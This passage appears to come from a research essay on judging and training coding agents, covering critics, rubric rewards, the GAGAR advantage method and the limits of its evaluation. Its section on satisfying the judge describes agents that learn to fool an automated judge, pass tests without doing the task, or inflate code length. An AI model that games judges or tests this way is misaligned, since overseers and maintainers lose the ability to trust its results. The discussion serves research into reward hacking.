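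Agents can also critique their own work. Pereira and colleagues had each of four models revise its own review before submitting it. All four found more of the known bugs this way, with gains of 3 to 13 points depending on the model and on which of three language models judged the reviews. Three developers labeled 60 of the reviews, and one of the judges matched their majority label on 71.7% of them.

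Every round of feedback takes a maintainer's time. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. Having a person name each fault improves the code, but the person still has to judge its quality.

### Picking the best of several attempts

If models compare patches better than they judge them one at a time, a harness could run the agent several times and have a model choose the best patch. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, trained such a model, called a critic, on records of people working with coding agents. Most of those records don't show whether the work was good, so the critic also learned to predict 24 features of the agent's behavior that a reader can identify in any record.

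When the critic picked one of eight attempts at SWE-bench tasks, the success rate was 15.9 points higher than with a random pick. That gain applies only where reranking was possible. Selection can't help if all eight attempts pass or all fail, so the improvement over a whole benchmark would be smaller. Success meant passing tests, so the result doesn't show whether the critic chose patches that maintainers would prefer.

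Evidence from real projects gives a rough idea of what selection could do for merge rates. In the study of performance fixes described earlier, a language model picked the merged fix over the rejected one in 33 of 40 pairs. Suppose 40% of an agent's patches are mergeable, and a model chooses between two independent attempts. Both are mergeable 16% of the time, and exactly one is 48% of the time. If the model picks the right one in 33 of 40 such cases, the chance of ending up with a mergeable patch is

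$0.16 + 0.48 \times \tfrac{33}{40} \approx 0.56$

Doubling the number of attempts would raise the merge rate from 40% to about 56%. That estimate rests on only 40 pairs, so the plausible range is about 48% to 61%. Two attempts at the same task are also likely to share faults, which would reduce the gain. No maintainers reviewed the model-selected patches in that study.

A critic trained on maintainers' decisions might also learn to score well by favoring patches with persuasive descriptions, whether or not the work is good. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) found that acceptance is fairly predictable from what a project can see at submission, and that the most useful clues are largely in the pull request's text and metadata. The paper recommends using its predictions to decide what to review first, not to accept or reject work.

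### How rubric rewards work

Selection leaves the agent unchanged, while training tries to make it write better patches in the first place. Reinforcement learning with a rubric adds a few steps to training on tests:

1. A person or a model writes a rubric for each task and breaks it into yes-or-no questions. For the `read_table` issue, these might include "Does a damaged file still give an error?" and "Does the patch leave unrelated files alone?"
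2. The agent attempts the task several times, and the tests run on each attempt.
3. A judge, usually a language model, answers every question for every patch.
4. A program turns the answers into a score and combines it with the test result.
5. Training makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. The agent then attempts new tasks, and the same judge scores those.

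*CODESKILL* (2026), which trains a model to write reusable guidance for coding agents, uses the simplest scoring rule:

$\text{rubric reward} = \dfrac{\text{questions answered yes}}{\text{all questions}}$

Under this rule, a subject counts for more if the rubric has more questions about it. Six questions on scope and two on documentation would make scope count three times as much as documentation, whether or not anyone intended that.

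*Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents GAGAR, a method that ranks attempts instead of scoring each one separately. It helped train Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 models. The judge is an agent that sees all the attempts at a task side by side, reads the code and can run checks. It must cite evidence for any criticism. It scores each passing patch from 1 to 5 on five criteria: whether the approach suits the problem, how precise the changes are, whether they are all necessary, whether they have side effects, and whether they fit the codebase.

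From these scores and rankings, each passing patch $i$ gets a quality factor $f_i$ between 0 and 1. If $\bar{r}$ is the share of attempts that passed and $\bar{f}$ is the average factor among them, a passing patch's advantage is

$A_i = (1-\bar{r})\,\dfrac{f_i}{\bar{f}}$

As an invented example, suppose five of eight attempts at the `read_table` issue pass. Three of those are equally clean, one is middling, and one is the patch that catches every error. With the factors that Dong and colleagues used, the advantages are:

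| Attempts | Quality factor | Advantage, tests only | Advantage with GAGAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 clean passes | 1 | +0.375 | +0.46 |
| 1 middling pass | 0.85 | +0.375 | +0.39 |
| 1 catch-all pass | 0.2 | +0.375 | +0.09 |
| 3 failures | | −0.625 | −0.625 |

The passing attempts still share a total credit of 1.875, but most of the catch-all patch's credit has moved to the better attempts. Keeping the total constant matters because when Dong and colleagues reduced the credit of poor patches without giving it to good ones, the agent's runs grew much longer and its test results became erratic.

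The catch-all patch still has a positive advantage, so training makes it slightly more likely. GAGAR also skips any task on which every attempt passes. Those tasks are some of the most useful examples, because quality is the only thing left to learn from them.

### What the training achieved, and who judged it

Dong and colleagues trained the smaller MiMo model twice, once with tests alone and once with GAGAR. After 28 training steps, the GAGAR version passed 62.2% of tasks on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, compared with 50.2% for the tests-only version. Much of that 12-point lead arose because the tests-only version had deteriorated from 58.5% at step 20. GAGAR's best score, 63.4% at step 44, is about 5 points above that step-20 score.

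To measure quality, Dong and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 grade both versions' patches on 30 DeepSWE tasks without knowing which version produced each patch. At the last step both runs reached, GAGAR's patches averaged 4.03 out of 5, compared with 3.70 for the other version. Among passing patches, GAGAR's had an average win rate of 69.8%. They take this as support for their goal of "merge-ready" code.

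This is fairly weak support. Opus 5 used the same five criteria that the training had rewarded, and it had been the training judge in an early version of the method. The comparison also came at step 28, when the tests-only run was at its worst. The result does show that training can move an agent toward a standard of quality without lowering its test scores, but no maintainer read any of the patches, so it doesn't show that maintainers would recognize that standard.

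Similarly, the verification training described earlier produced a clear gain only when the reward covered verification directly. Agents seem to improve at whatever their training measures, which is encouraging only if the measure is right.

### Learning to satisfy the judge

Just as agents can learn to pass tests without doing the task properly, they can learn to produce what a judge scores highly. The Qwen Team's models did this by writing longer code.

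Shi and colleagues' figures show how hard this would be to detect. Their judge accepted 93% of valid patches and 31% of invalid ones. Because 38% of the patches were valid, it accepted about 55% overall. Imagine that an agent trains against this judge until the judge accepts 75% of its patches. Two very different changes could produce that result:

- The agent has learned to write better patches. The share of valid ones has risen from 38% to about 71%, and the judge is fooled as often as before.
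- The agent has learned to fool the judge. Still only 38% of its patches are valid, but the judge now accepts 64% of the invalid ones.

The judge's scores are the same either way, so only an outside check can distinguish the two cases. A second model may not be enough if it misses the same problems as the first.

GAGAR partly limits the damage by having the judge rank only patches that have passed the tests, so an agent can't earn credit for a patch that fails them by making it look good. But it can still earn credit for making one passing patch look better than its others. The judge also stays fixed throughout training. For the larger MiMo model, the judge is an earlier checkpoint of the same model, so the agent may eventually become better at making patches look good than the judge is at spotting their flaws. Dong and colleagues don't report testing for this.

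Automated judges and people seem to disagree most where quality depends on taste. *The Verification Horizon* describes the gap between how machines evaluate web pages and how people perceive them as an open problem.

### An unused ability or a missing one

A model that recognizes good work but doesn't produce it probably lacks training or instructions that make it use that ability. Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 criticized tests like its own, Claude Opus 4.5 found the Open Library fault as soon as it was told to look for bugs, and Haiku named defects in patches it then accepted. These are mostly specific faults that a careful reader can point to in the code. These cases suggest that prompting and training should help, as the weak reading of the training argument predicts.

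Agents appear to do less well at deciding what the standard should be. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted rubrics with requirements that a good fix didn't need to meet, and its verdicts improved a lot when engineers corrected the rubrics. Review tools made sensible comments but missed most of the objections that people had raised. Haiku may have had the same problem when it accepted defects it had already named, because it had to decide how much each one mattered. In these cases the models fell short at recognizing good work as well as producing it, which looks more like a missing ability. They may also have lacked information, because a maintainer knows things about a project's history and users that aren't in the repository.

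A general skill should carry over to criteria that training never rewarded. GAGAR would be a good place to start testing this, because its five criteria don't include tests or documentation, two of the areas in which METR's reviewers found the most faults. Researchers could train two copies of a model, one on tests alone and one with GAGAR, and choose versions with similar pass rates. Both would then work on repositories absent from their training. Maintainers would review the patches without knowing their source, with human patches mixed in as METR did. They would rate tests and documentation separately from scope and style. Both copies would also review other agents' patches, to show whether they had become better at recognizing good work as well as producing it.

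Dong and colleagues didn't run this experiment, and it wasn't part of any of the studies of judges, feedback or selection described above. If the GAGAR copy also wrote better tests and documentation, that would be good evidence that training had taught it something general about quality. If only its scope and style improved, developers would have to reward each aspect of good work separately, and could reward only the aspects somebody had thought to write down.
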